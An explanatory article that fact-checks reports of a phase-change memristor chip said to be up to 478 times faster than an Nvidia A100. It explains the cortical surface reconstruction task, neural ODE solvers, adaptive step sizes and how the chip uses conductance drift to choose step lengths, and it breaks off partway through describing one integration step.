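# The July 2026 claim that a new AI chip is 478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU

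## What was reported in July 2026 and where the number came from

In July 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built a chip up to 478 times faster than a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia, the American company whose GPUs do much of the world's AI computing. Elmarhar (2026) wrote in *A New AI Chip Is Reportedly 478× Faster Than an NVIDIA GPU*, published by the Moroccan outlet La Nouvelle Tribune on 10 July, that the figure applies only to certain highly specialised tasks the chip was designed for, not to gaming, graphics or AI work in general. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, had published much the same warning some days earlier and attributed it to the scientists.

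The caveat is correct, but it leaves out which task the researchers timed and how much of the timing came from a physical chip. The 478 figure comes from one sentence in the abstract of a paper in the journal *Science*, which gives a range from about 50 to 478. That sentence is hard to judge without knowing a few basic terms.

### GPUs, latency and the memory bottleneck

A GPU is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires the same calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks use the same kind of bulk arithmetic, so most AI models now run on GPUs. The claim compares the new chip with the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced for data centres in 2020.

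The 478 is a speedup, which is the time the A100 needs for a job divided by the time the new system needs for the same job. At that ratio, the new system finishes in about 0.2% of the A100's time. Both times are latencies, measured from the start of one job to its result. Latency differs from throughput, the number of jobs a machine finishes per second.

One hypothetical machine takes 100 milliseconds per job but works on 50 jobs at once. Another takes 2 milliseconds per job but works on only one at a time. The second machine is 50 times faster in latency, but the two have the same throughput of 500 jobs a second. Much of a GPU's usefulness comes from running many jobs together, so a latency ratio doesn't show how many stored brain scans a hospital could process overnight. Latency is still the right measure for a surgeon waiting on a single result.

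The researchers' explanation for the gain starts with memory. Conventional computing hardware, including GPUs, stores data in one place and does arithmetic in another. Moving numbers to the processor and results back takes time, and it takes energy because the machine must charge and discharge wires to send each signal. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Guangming Daily, compares the processor to a clerk in a room lined with filing cabinets, who has to get up for the data before each calculation and walk back afterwards.

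In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the cabinets. A memory cell can store a number as its conductance, G, which is a measure of how easily current passes through it. Apply a voltage V and, by Ohm's law, the current is G × V, so the cell has done a multiplication. If many cells feed the same wire, their currents add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

Neural networks mostly compute sums of products like this one. IBM Research, which has built chips on the same principle, says the benefit is that the machine no longer has to keep sending data between memory and processor. IBM's chips and the Chinese one both use phase-change memory, in which how well a cell conducts electricity depends on how much of its material is crystalline and how much is glassy.

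Xin Zheng and Ilia Valov, of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, wrote the commentary that *Science* ran alongside the paper. According to its published Chinese translation, *利用物理特性实现存内计算* (Zheng and Valov, 2026), moving the network's weights (its stored numbers) accounts for about a quarter of the total delay when conventional hardware does this kind of calculation. Removing that delay gives a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3. The share on an A100 may differ, but keeping the weights in memory can hardly explain a fiftyfold gain by itself, let alone a 478-fold one. For the rest, Zheng and Valov point to the many other reads, writes and multiplications that go into choosing each time step, which the new chip handles in an unusual way. Elmarhar attributed the speed to in-memory computing in general, which is only a partial explanation.

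### The paper and its abstract

*Science* published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) on 2 July. It was already early on 3 July in Beijing, so many Chinese reports give the later date. Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed* lists 17 authors, with Lei Cai first. Cai has since joined the Beijing University of Chemical Technology, which announced the paper in *Important Research Achievements Published by Dr. Cai Lei* (2026).

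Yang Yuchao's group at Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits did the work with Song Zhitang's group at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yang is the corresponding author.

The abstract, which a co-author has put on a personal website, concerns hardware for neural dynamical systems. In such a system a neural network supplies the rate at which something is changing, and a solver uses that rate to move the thing forward through time in small steps. The team fabricated a chip for surface reconstruction and reports a latency of 2.12 milliseconds for a single iteration. The abstract also contains three ratios, against two different rivals:

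| What the researchers compared | Rival | Ratio in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Other hardware for neural dynamical systems | 3.82 to 36.27 times faster |
| Power | Other hardware for neural dynamical systems | 11.75 to 24.73 times less |
| End-to-end latency | Nvidia A100 | 50.38 to 478.18 times better |
| Power | Nvidia A100 | None |

Peking University's English account, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), identifies the competing chips in the first two rows as application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one kind of job. Only one of the three ratios involves a GPU, and it compares only time.

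The 478 figure is also partly calculated, because the paper reports an end-to-end latency obtained "through hardware measurements and simulations". Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI research, likewise says in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (2026) that the tests combine the chip's measured latency with a simulation of the whole system. This is an acceptable method, and chip researchers often fabricate the new part of a machine and model the rest. But the abstract doesn't specify how much of the total time the team measured and how much it simulated.

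### What changed on the way to the headlines

On 3 July the School of Integrated Circuits announced the chip on its WeChat account, and the technology site IT Home relayed the post a day later. IT Home's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) gives the full range, a speedup of 50 to 478 times in tasks such as reconstructing the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Guangming Daily gave the same range in its opening paragraph on 4 July, but only 478.18 appears further down, where Yang describes the results. Peking University's English account of 20 July also gives only the top figure, as "up to" 478 times. Headline writers were therefore not solely responsible for dropping the lower figure, since the team and the university sometimes left it out too.

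Some headlines dropped the "up to". The Chinese gaming site 3DM did so on the afternoon of 4 July in *北大研发首款神经动力学芯片 比英伟达GPU提速478倍* (2026). That evening, Chik (2026) kept "up to" in the South China Morning Post headline *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, gave the full range in the text, and quoted Yang from Guangming Daily. Within hours, the Spanish service of the Russian broadcaster RT picked up the Post's story. RT en Español's *Científicos chinos crean un chip casi 500 veces más rápido* (2026) has "almost 500 times" in the headline but 50 to 478 in the text. Two days later, a headline in the Telugu-language daily Andhrajyothy (2026) also gave 478 without "up to".

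The top of the range is about nine and a half times the bottom, so someone who has seen only the 478 figure could overestimate the speedup of a particular run by nearly a factor of ten. Zheng and Valov, who round the range to between 50 and 470, tie it to the error tolerances and mesh resolutions that the paper reports. This caveat is more useful than "specialised tasks" because the ratio changes with these settings even when the task stays the same. Maier warns readers against an editorial summary that gives an even larger speedup of "up to 5,089×", which does not appear in the paper's abstract.

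Coverage of the claim omitted the words "and simulations" more often than the range. Guangming Daily, Chik, Elmarhar and Peking University all left them out, and 3DM went further by describing the numbers as measured data. GeekRadar handled this better in December 2026, when *Science* published a paper on a different memristor chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) states in its summary line that the one-microsecond result came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

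The power saving was also reported against a different baseline. The abstract gives it relative to other specialised hardware. Elmarhar instead wrote "significantly less power than conventional GPU-based systems", in the same sentence as the 50 to 478 range, and Neuroscience News said the chip outruns an A100 "while drawing a fraction of the power". The power claim is very probably true, since an A100 can draw up to 400 watts and a small research chip should need far less. But neither the abstract nor the university's account gives a power ratio against the A100, so any specific number is someone's estimate.

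In an explanatory box, Guangming Daily claims more loosely that energy efficiency rises by tens or even hundreds of times, without naming what the chip is compared with. This range may come from multiplying the abstract's speed and power figures. Energy is power times time, so a chip that is 3.82 times faster on 11.75 times less power uses about 45 times less energy per job, and the two upper figures multiply to about 900. However, the abstract doesn't establish that the two lower figures come from the same comparison, or that the two upper ones do. If the claim did come from this calculation, it is again a comparison with specialised chips, not GPUs.

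The phrase "state-of-the-art" also changed its meaning. In the paper it refers to the competing specialised hardware, but in Chik's article it describes the A100 systems. Guangming Daily likewise wrote of an advanced foreign GPU. The A100 was six years old by then, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names a later Nvidia chip, the B200, as the leading Western GPU.

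Chik also ran two results together. Chik writes that the chip can reconstruct a brain surface in less than half a second, "making it" 50 to 478 times faster than the A100, which reads as though one running time applied to the whole range. The half-second run is the one with the fiftyfold speedup. *A Chip Smaller Than a Grain of Rice Reconstructs the Brain*, published later on the website Live in the Future, multiplies half a second by 478 to get about four minutes for the A100, although the longest A100 time in Maier's account is 21 seconds. It then uses the four-minute figure to calculate an energy saving of roughly a million to one.

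The university's own English headline of 20 July was the boldest rewording, announcing the world's first chip to match the speed of the human brain. Neuroscience News repeated the claim and added "Brain-Speed Simulation" to its list of key facts. The claim is not in the abstract. Zheng and Valov come closest to supporting it in their commentary, where they write that electrical signals in the cortex carry information over tens of milliseconds and that a real-time simulation needs delays below 10 milliseconds. The chip's time of 2.12 milliseconds is well under that limit, but it covers only one iteration of a calculation, and a brain does a great deal in parallel in the same time. In the task behind the 478 figure, the chip works out the shape of the brain's folded surface from a scan and does not imitate the firing of neurons.

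## Identifying the timed task: rebuilding the brain's surface from a scan

Cortical surface reconstruction turns a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head into a three-dimensional model of the cortex. The scan is a block of small cubes called voxels, each with one brightness value. If each voxel is one cubic millimetre, a block big enough for an adult brain contains about eight million of them. The cortex is a folded sheet of grey matter about 2.6 millimetres thick on average, so in many places it is just two or three voxels deep.

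The output is a set of meshes, each a list of points, called vertices, joined by straight edges into triangles. Each half of the brain needs two meshes. The white-matter surface follows the boundary between the cortex and the nerve fibres beneath it, and the pial surface follows the boundary between the cortex and the fluid outside. *CortexODE* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) used roughly 120,000 to 160,000 vertices for each adult mesh. 刁 (2026) reported in the China Science Daily article *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that the chip's task was to reconstruct the white-matter and grey-matter surfaces, which are almost certainly the same pair under slightly different names.

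### What the meshes are for and what can be wrong with them

From the two surfaces, researchers can measure how thick the cortex is at each point, as well as its area and volume. In *SimCortex v2*, Moradkhani and Bouix (2026) list studies that use such measurements to follow brain development and ageing, and to look for changes in Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. The expected changes are small, so a faulty mesh can easily hide or imitate them.

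One kind of fault concerns the mesh's topology, meaning how its parts connect regardless of their shape. The genus of a closed surface is the number of handles it has. A sphere has genus 0, while a doughnut or a coffee mug has genus 1. Any genus 0 surface, however crumpled, can be stretched into a sphere without tearing it or gluing parts together. Each half of the cortex should have genus 0 once the software has cut it away from the brain stem and the other half.

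Software can check the genus by counting. If a closed mesh has V vertices, E edges and F triangles, then

V − E + F = 2 − 2g

where g is the genus. A tetrahedron has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces, which gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, so its genus is 0. Ma and colleagues used this count to confirm that their meshes had the right topology.

Wrong topology usually comes from blur. Two sides of a narrow fold may lie so close together that a single voxel contains a bit of both, and the software then builds a bridge between them. This bridge, called a handle, creates a shortcut between two parts of the cortex that are far apart along the real surface. Handles also make it harder to compare people's brains. FreeSurfer, the standard software for this job, inflates each surface into a sphere and lines up the folds, but a surface with a handle has no invertible map to a sphere. Fischl (2012) explains that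 a correct topology allows such a map, so that each point on one brain corresponds to exactly one point on the other.

Self-intersection is a separate fault, in which one part of the mesh passes through another. The count above can't detect it, because V, E and F don't depend on where the vertices are. Ma and colleagues tested how much it matters by taking good meshes and swapping the positions of neighbouring vertices along 0.4% of the edges. This raised the share of self-intersecting triangles from about 0.1% to 3.2%. The average distance to the reference surface hardly changed, but the measured area of one hemisphere rose by 2.5%, from 1,079 to 1,106 square centimetres.

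### How FreeSurfer builds the surfaces

*Cortical Surface-Based Analysis* (Dale, Fischl and Sereno, 1999) described the method behind FreeSurfer. The manual page for FreeSurfer's *recon-all*, the command that runs the whole process, lists 31 stages, but the outline is simpler.

The software first evens out the brightness of the scan, removes the skull and labels the white-matter voxels. It then separates the two hemispheres from each other and from the brain stem, fills in each one, and covers the solid with triangles. This first mesh is blocky because every triangle lies on the face of a voxel. The software smooths the mesh, inflates it and stretches it roughly onto a sphere to find the holes and handles. A repair program then alters the original mesh to remove them.

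FreeSurfer places the surfaces precisely only after the repair. It adjusts the mesh to follow the change in brightness between white and grey matter, which gives the white-matter surface. It then expands that surface outwards to the change between grey matter and fluid, which gives the pial surface.

The repair stage removes every topological defect, but FreeSurfer's guidance is still to check the result against the scan, because a repaired surface can have the right genus and the wrong anatomy. The repair also can't compensate for errors in the white-matter labelling it starts from. Lesions and gliomas (a kind of brain tumour) often leave holes in that labelling, according to Andy's Brain Book's *FreeSurfer Tutorial #12*, although such errors are uncommon in healthy people. Researchers looked for alternatives mainly because FreeSurfer takes hours per brain.

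### Letting a neural network move the surface

The newer approach avoids most of the repair work by starting with a mesh that already has genus 0 and moving it into place. It relies on an idea from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. In a residual network, a common type of neural network, each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives:

h_next = h + f(h)

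Chen and colleagues treated each correction as one short step of a continuous motion. With more and more layers and smaller and smaller corrections, the formula becomes a differential equation:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

The network f now supplies only the rate of change, and the solver computes the final value of h. In a test on handwritten digits, this arrangement misclassified 0.42% of the images, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many adjustable parameters. The chip's neural dynamical system pairs a network with a solver in the same way. 刁 dates such systems to 1980, but the version with a trained network and a general-purpose solver is much more recent.

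For the cortex, the thing that moves is the position x of each vertex, and the equation is dx/dt = f(x, t). A run goes as follows:

1. Start with a closed mesh of genus 0.
2. For each vertex, read the brightness of the scan around that point and feed it to the network together with the vertex's coordinates. The network returns a velocity, which is a direction and a speed.
3. Move every vertex a short distance along its velocity.
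4. Repeat from the new positions until t reaches a fixed end time.

Training has adjusted the network so that the surface should fit the scan at the end of the run, and the program doesn't check the fit along the way. For each vertex, CortexODE's network takes in a 5 × 5 × 5 block of brightness values at each of three levels of magnification, or 375 values in all. It has about 329,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by modern AI standards. Ma and colleagues trained it to match surfaces from FreeSurfer and similar software, so the new method still depends on the older tools for its training examples.

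Programs differ in the shape they start from. *CorticalFlow* (Lebrat, Santa Cruz and colleagues, 2022) starts with the same simple template for everyone and deforms it in three stages, the last with 435,000 vertices. Pushing such a smooth shape into deep, narrow folds is difficult, so CortexODE starts much closer to the final surface. It labels the white matter with a separate neural network, repairs the topology with a fast version of an older algorithm, and extracts a surface just outside the white matter. One trained network shrinks this surface onto the white-matter boundary, and another expands a slightly inflated copy of the result to the pial boundary. The survey *From Pixels to Polygons* (2025) lists both programs, along with V2C-Flow, among the flow-based methods.

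Neither Zheng and Valov nor 刁 specifies which starting surface the chip's designers used. The choice matters for any timing because, in a program like CortexODE, the labelling and repair are extra jobs that finish before the solver starts.

### Why a smooth flow keeps the topology, and where computers break it

The guarantee depends on the velocity changing smoothly from place to place. The velocities of any two points may differ by at most the distance between the points times a constant L, called the Lipschitz constant. When such an L exists, each starting point has exactly one path.

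Two points that start apart can then never meet. If they did, they would have the same position and velocity where they met. Tracing their motion backwards from there would give only one path, so they would have been the same point all along. Neighbouring points also stay neighbours, so the surface cannot tear. Lebrat and colleagues conclude that a sphere moving in such a flow keeps genus 0 and never intersects itself.

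A simple one-dimensional example is dx/dt = −x, in which every point moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. Here L is 1. The gap between points that start at 1 and 2 shrinks from 1 to about 0.37 after one unit of time, but it never reaches zero.

A computer can't follow the flow continuously, so the solver takes steps. The simplest solver, Euler's method, assumes that the velocity stays constant during a step of length h:

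x_new = x + h × f(x)

For dx/dt = −x, each step of size h multiplies every position by 1 − h. A step of 0.5 halves all the positions and keeps the points in order. A step of 1 sends every point to zero. A step of 1.5 sends 1 to −0.5 and 2 to −1, reversing their order, which in three dimensions would push one part of a surface through another. Lebrat and colleagues prove that, in general, an Euler step is safe if h × L is less than 1.

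For one of CortexODE's trained networks, Ma and colleagues calculated an upper bound on L of about 94, so the guarantee needs at least 95 Euler steps per unit of time. Their program normally uses 20. Most of the surface still doesn't intersect itself, but when they ran one network with steps of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the share of self-intersecting triangles rose from about 0.12% to 0.48%. The measured cortex also became 0.03 millimetres thicker and about 2% larger in volume.

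Short steps don't solve the problem completely, because the solver moves only the vertices. In a true flow, a straight edge between two vertices would bend as it moved. The program draws a new straight edge between the new positions, and that edge may cut through another part of the mesh. Ma and colleagues still found some self-intersections with steps short enough to satisfy the rule, which they blame partly on the long steps they had used in training to save time.

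The no-crossing argument also covers only points that move in the same flow. If a program moves the white-matter and pial surfaces separately, one can pass through the other. Moradkhani and Bouix tested this on 560 scans from 14 collections. Every competing program they ran produced at least one collision between surfaces in every scan. Their own program, which moves all four surfaces in a single flow, produced no detectable collisions in 92% of the scans. Zheng and Valov suitably claim only that the chip keeps genus 0 and reduces the artefacts from geometric conflicts, and a reduction is about as much as any of these methods can offer.

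### How the solver chooses its steps

Long steps are less accurate, and short steps take more work. According to 刁, the result becomes unstable if the steps are too large, and the calculation never finishes if they are too small. Many solvers therefore use an adaptive step size. They estimate the error of each step and compare it with an error tolerance, the largest numerical error allowed in one step. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, the solver discards the step and tries a shorter one.

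One way to estimate the error is to cover the same interval twice, once in a single step and once in two half-steps. If the two results are close, the step was probably short enough. The example here is again dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, with Euler's method and a tolerance of 0.01.

A full step of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Two half-steps of 0.25 give 0.75 and then 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The answers differ by 0.0625, more than six times the tolerance, so the solver rejects the step. With a step of 0.1, the answers are 0.9 and 0.9025. These differ by 0.0025, so the solver accepts the step.

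| Step | One full step | Two half-steps | Difference | Decision at a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.01 | Accept, just |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | Accept |

In this example the difference is always x × h²/4, so a step five times shorter has an estimated error 25 times smaller. A good solver uses this relationship to choose its next attempt. After the rejection at 0.5, it can calculate that 0.2 is the longest acceptable step, instead of trying 0.1 and doing twice the necessary work. The best step also lengthens as the point slows down, reaching 0.4 when x has fallen to 0.25.

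A rejected step wastes most of the work that went into it. This search for a step length accounts for the extra reads, writes and multiplications that Zheng and Valov identify, and the chip's designers set out to replace it.

### Four network evaluations per step

According to Maier, the chip uses the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, or RK4, which is far more accurate than Euler's method. RK4 samples the velocity four times in each step and takes a weighted average. CortexODE's network ignores t, and in that case the formulas are:

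k₁ = f(x)

k₂ = f(x + h × k₁/2)

k₃ = f(x + h × k₂/2)

k₄ = f(x + h × k₃)

x_new = x + h × (k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)/6

The first sample is the velocity at the start of the step. The second is an estimate of the velocity at the middle, the third is a better estimate at the same point, calculated using the second, and the fourth is an estimate at the end.

For dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1 with a step of 0.5, the four samples are −1, −0.75, −0.8125 and about −0.594, which give a new position of 0.60677. The exact answer is 0.60653, so RK4 is off by about 0.00024. Euler's method with the same step is off by 0.107, an error more than 400 times larger, though RK4 takes four times the computation.

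The solver runs the network once per vertex for each sample. A single RK4 step takes four samples, so a mesh of 150,000 vertices needs 600,000 network runs before any check of the error. If the solver checks the error by repeating the step as two half-steps, each attempt takes 11 samples per vertex, since the full step and the first half-step share their starting sample. Other schemes, such as the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, need fewer samples because they get two estimates of different accuracy from mostly the same ones.

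Chen and colleagues found that their model's running time was proportional to the number of times the solver called the network, so the tolerance directly affects the time. With RK4, the error in one step shrinks roughly as the fifth power of the step length. In the example above, halving the step from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the error from 0.00024 to about 0.0000078, a factor of 31, close to the expected 2⁵ = 32.

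The same rule gives the price of a tighter tolerance. If the error in each step has to be a million times smaller, the steps have to be shorter by the fifth root of a million:

1,000,000^(1/5) ≈ 15.8

The solver then needs about 16 times as many steps, and so about 16 times as many network runs, to cover the same stretch of time. That increase is small relative to the gain in precision, but it is a large change in running time for what is nominally the same task. Maier reports tolerances from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷ for the chip's runs, a factor of a million. The real increase may be less than sixteenfold, because the fifth-power rule holds only for fairly short steps, and at a very loose tolerance the solver may already cover the whole stretch in a step or two.

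A solver with a tight tolerance can still produce an anatomically wrong surface, because it closely follows the network's velocities even when they are slightly wrong. Ma and colleagues saw a hint of this when they shortened the steps of a network trained with Euler's method. The surface had fewer self-intersections but was slightly further from the reference. Chen and colleagues suggested that users could train a model at high accuracy and then run it at lower accuracy to save time.

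CortexODE rescales its coordinates to run from −1 to 1 across a scan about 200 millimetres wide, so one unit is about 100 millimetres. If the chip's designers used the same scale, a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ would limit the error in each step to about 10 nanometres, a hundred-thousandth of a voxel's width. A tolerance of 10⁻¹ would allow an error of about 10 millimetres. Points move less than 3 millimetres on average from the white-matter surface to the pial surface, so the solver would hardly ever reject a step at the looser tolerance.

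## How the chip does the task

A solver of this kind spends its time running a small neural network and looking for a step length that meets the tolerance. The chip does both with phase-change memristors. A memristor is a circuit element whose resistance depends on past currents through it and stays the same when the power is off. Some memristors hold the network's weights. Others hold the length of the time step, and the designers adjust these using a well-known defect of the material.

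### The phase-change cell

Each cell contains a tiny piece of material between two electrodes. Maier identifies the material as GST, a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

Short electrical pulses heat the material to switch it between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a glassy state, which conducts badly. *Tutorial: Brain-Inspired Computing using Phase-Change Memory Devices* (Sebastian, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of pulse. A RESET pulse melts part of the material, at about 600 °C, and then stops abruptly. The melt cools too fast for its atoms to line up, so it freezes into a glass that obstructs the current. A SET pulse warms the glass to around 400 °C, the temperature at which crystals grow fastest, and the cell conducts better again. To read the cell, a circuit applies a voltage too small to change the material.

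Ordinary phase-change memory can use the two extremes to store one bit, but a cell can also be partly crystalline and partly glassy, with a conductance in between. A stronger RESET pulse melts more of the material and leaves a lower conductance. Repeated identical SET pulses gradually shrink the glassy region and raise the conductance, but repeated RESET pulses don't enlarge the glassy region in the same gradual way. Results vary from one pulse to the next, so the chip's circuits write a value, read it back and correct it until it is close enough to the target.

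According to Maier, the chip's conductances range from about 5 to 45 microsiemens (µS), with a spread of less than 1 µS. One microsiemens lets through one microampere per volt. A cell can have up to 16 levels, or four bits, which is less precise than the 16 or 32 bits a GPU commonly uses for each weight.

### Multiplying with an array of cells

The sums of products in one layer of a neural network amount to multiplying a list of inputs (a vector) by a grid of weights (a matrix), which an array of memory cells can do in one operation. The inputs become voltages on the rows, the weights are the conductances of the cells, and the answers are the currents that come out of the columns. With two rows and two columns:

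| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 40 µS | 20 µS |
| Current out of the column | 9 µA | 7 µA |

By Ohm's law, the top cell in column A passes 10 × 0.1 = 1 µA and the one below it passes 40 × 0.2 = 8 µA. Both currents flow into the same wire, which therefore carries 9 µA. Column B gives 3 + 4 = 7 µA. In matrix notation, the array has worked out

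[10 40; 30 20] × [0.1; 0.2] = [9; 7]

where a semicolon starts a new row.

A program would need four multiplications and two additions for this, but the array needs only one read, whatever its size. Maier describes network matrices of 32 × 32, 64 × 64 or 128 × 128, so the largest involves 16,384 multiplications at once.

Because a conductance can't be negative, the chip uses two cells for each weight and subtracts the current through the "negative" cell from the current through the "positive" one. If the 30 µS weight in the table were −30 µS, for example, its positive cell could have a conductance of 5 µS and its negative cell 35 µS. The 20 µS weight below it could use 25 µS in the positive cell and 5 µS in the negative. The positive column would then carry 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 µA and the negative column 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 µA. The difference is 1 µA, which matches 0.1 × (−30) + 0.2 × 20.

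According to Maier, each pair has eight positive and eight negative levels, with sizes from 10 to 45 µS. If the levels are evenly spaced, neighbours are 5 µS apart, well above the spread. The "16 levels" that Maier elsewhere attributes to a single cell may be the 16 signed values of a pair. Either way, a weight has about four bits.

An analogue-to-digital converter turns the column currents into numbers. The chip uses the successive-approximation type, which halves the possible range with each comparison. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 16 µA and the current is 9.4. The converter checks whether the current is above 8 (yes), above 12 (no), above 10 (no) and above 9 (yes), and reports 9. Each extra bit of precision takes one more comparison.

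Analogue arithmetic of this kind is fast but imprecise. Sebastian and colleagues report a test in which a phase-change chip multiplied a 256 × 256 matrix by a vector with a precision comparable to four-bit arithmetic. They attribute most of the error to fluctuations in the cells' conductance. Some are random noise, but one is fairly predictable.

### Why conductance drifts, and why designers usually fight it

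Glass that has frozen suddenly isn't in its most stable arrangement. Its atoms go on settling after the pulse has ended, and the cell's resistance rises as they do. This is conductance drift, and it follows a simple law:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t is the time since writing, t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is the drift exponent, which sets how strong the drift is. If ν is 0.05, a tenfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. A cell that measures 20 µS one second after writing will measure 17.8 µS after ten seconds and 15.9 µS after a hundred. It will take about a million seconds, or 12 days, to fall to 10 µS.

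This is a serious fault for stored weights. With levels 5 µS apart, a cell that starts at 45 µS and loses 11% ends up at 40 µS, the next level down. (A highly conductive cell would probably drift less than that, because its material is mostly crystalline and ν is larger for glass.) In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), uncorrected drift reduced an image-recognition network to random guessing, at 10% accuracy, within about 1,000 seconds.

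One remedy, described in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023), is to rescale the outputs without rewriting the cells. Just after writing the weights, the machine runs some known test inputs and records the total size of the outputs. It runs the same inputs again before later use. If the total has fallen to, for example, 71% of the original, the machine multiplies every output by 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

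This rescaling corrects only the average loss of conductance, but the exponent differs from cell to cell. For example, if two cells have exponents of 0.03 and 0.07, the first keeps 81% of its conductance and the second 62% when the time since writing grows a thousandfold. After rescaling by their average, the first is still about 14% too strong and the second about 14% too weak.

Other researchers have tried to counter drift through the circuit or the material. Pareschi, Setti and colleagues compensated for it in a phase-change computing array by combining circuit design with a software correction. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Phase-change heterostructure enables ultralow noise and drift for memory operation*, reduced it by building the cell from layers of different materials. To eliminate drift, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *No-drift phase-change memory alloy for neuromorphic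 computing*, designed an alloy of chromium and tellurium whose glassy form lacks the structural features that change with age. They tested it in a vehicle that follows a path automatically. One author is Zhitang Song, very probably the Song Zhitang who co-led the work on the new chip, which exploits drift.

PCM-trace, an earlier work cited in *Analog Alchemy* (2024), had already used drift for "eligibility traces", the fading records of recent activity that some learning rules require. The new idea in the *Science* paper is to use drift to choose a solver's time step.

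### Using a cell's conductance as the step length

According to TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World’s First Phase-Change Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip*, searching for a step length takes more time than any other part of solving a neural dynamical system. Three of the chip's designers had already tried to shorten this search with digital hardware. In *Accelerating Neural-ODE Inference on FPGAs with Two-Stage Structured Pruning*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Their solver based each search on the steps it had accepted before, which cut search time by up to 77%. They also removed more than 60% of the network's computation.

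That accelerator ran up to 18 times faster than software on an A100 without using phase-change memory. Some of the new chip's advantage over a GPU therefore probably comes from building hardware for this one kind of calculation, and would remain if the designers replaced the memristors with ordinary circuits.

The new design moves the step length into the memory. 刁 reports that the designers encode it as the conductance of a phase-change cell. They change the step by changing the conductance. A SET pulse raises it, a RESET pulse lowers it abruptly, and drift lowers it slowly and by small amounts. Maier describes the search as a "greedy SET-RESET-DRIFT sequence". A greedy method takes whatever looks best at each moment without planning ahead.

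The sources don't give the exact mapping from conductance to step length, but a toy example shows how such a search could work. Suppose each microsiemens stands for a step of 0.01. The equation is again dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, with Euler's method and a tolerance of 0.01. For a step of h, the estimated error is h²/4.

| Action | Conductance | Step length | Estimated error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
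| SET pulse | 45 µS | 0.45 | 0.051 | Reject |
| Partial RESET pulse | 22 µS | 0.22 | 0.0121 | Reject |
| Drift, with ν = 0.05, until the time since the pulse has grown tenfold | 19.6 µS | 0.196 | 0.0096 | Accept |

Pulses make the large changes in step length, and drift makes the small one. Drift takes the cell through all the values between two levels, so the solver has far more step lengths to choose from than 16 fixed levels would give it. This is why 刁 calls the mechanism fine-grained. In this version, drift can only shorten the step, so the chip needs another SET pulse when the surface reaches an easier stretch where a longer step would do.

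A cell's conductance drifts for days, but the drift can still speed up a calculation because it is fastest just after a pulse. The law depends on the ratio of two times, so with ν = 0.05 the cell loses about 11% of its conductance between one and ten days and, if the law holds so soon after writing, the same share between one and ten microseconds. Each pulse restarts the drift. Guangming Daily says the change is predictable and controllable within a certain time window, and the designers measured the drift exponent separately for each conductance state.

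Encoding the step length as a conductance also lets the cell multiply it by a velocity, which the solver has to do next. If a voltage represents the velocity, the current through the cell represents the product. For example, a velocity of 1, represented by 0.1 V, across a cell at 20 µS gives 2 µA without a digital multiplier. This account of the circuit is an inference, but it fits 刁's statement that the design reduces the need for multipliers, adders, reads and writes.

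Some memristor solvers work differently. *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025) describes one that pairs a memristor array for matrix multiplication with a separate digital processor. Another approach uses an analogue circuit that integrates continuously, so there is no step length to choose. The new chip still works in steps, but their length is chosen in the memory.

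### One integration step

The network's weights come from earlier training and stay fixed during a run, as Zheng and Valov explain. Maier's description of the loop, combined with the RK4 formulas, gives this sequence for one step:

1. Circuits at the edge of the weight array convert the current state, such as a vertex's position, into voltages.
2. The array multiplies them by the weights, and the converter turns the column currents into numbers. After the remaining layers of the network, the result is k₁, the first velocity sample.
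3. The chip runs the network three more times, at trial positions, to obtain k₂, k₃ and k₄.
4. A separate drift array provides the step length. The chip scales the four samples by it and adds them up to get the next state.
5. If the estimated error exceeds the tolerance, the chip sends new pulses to the drift array and tries a shorter step. Otherwise it moves on.

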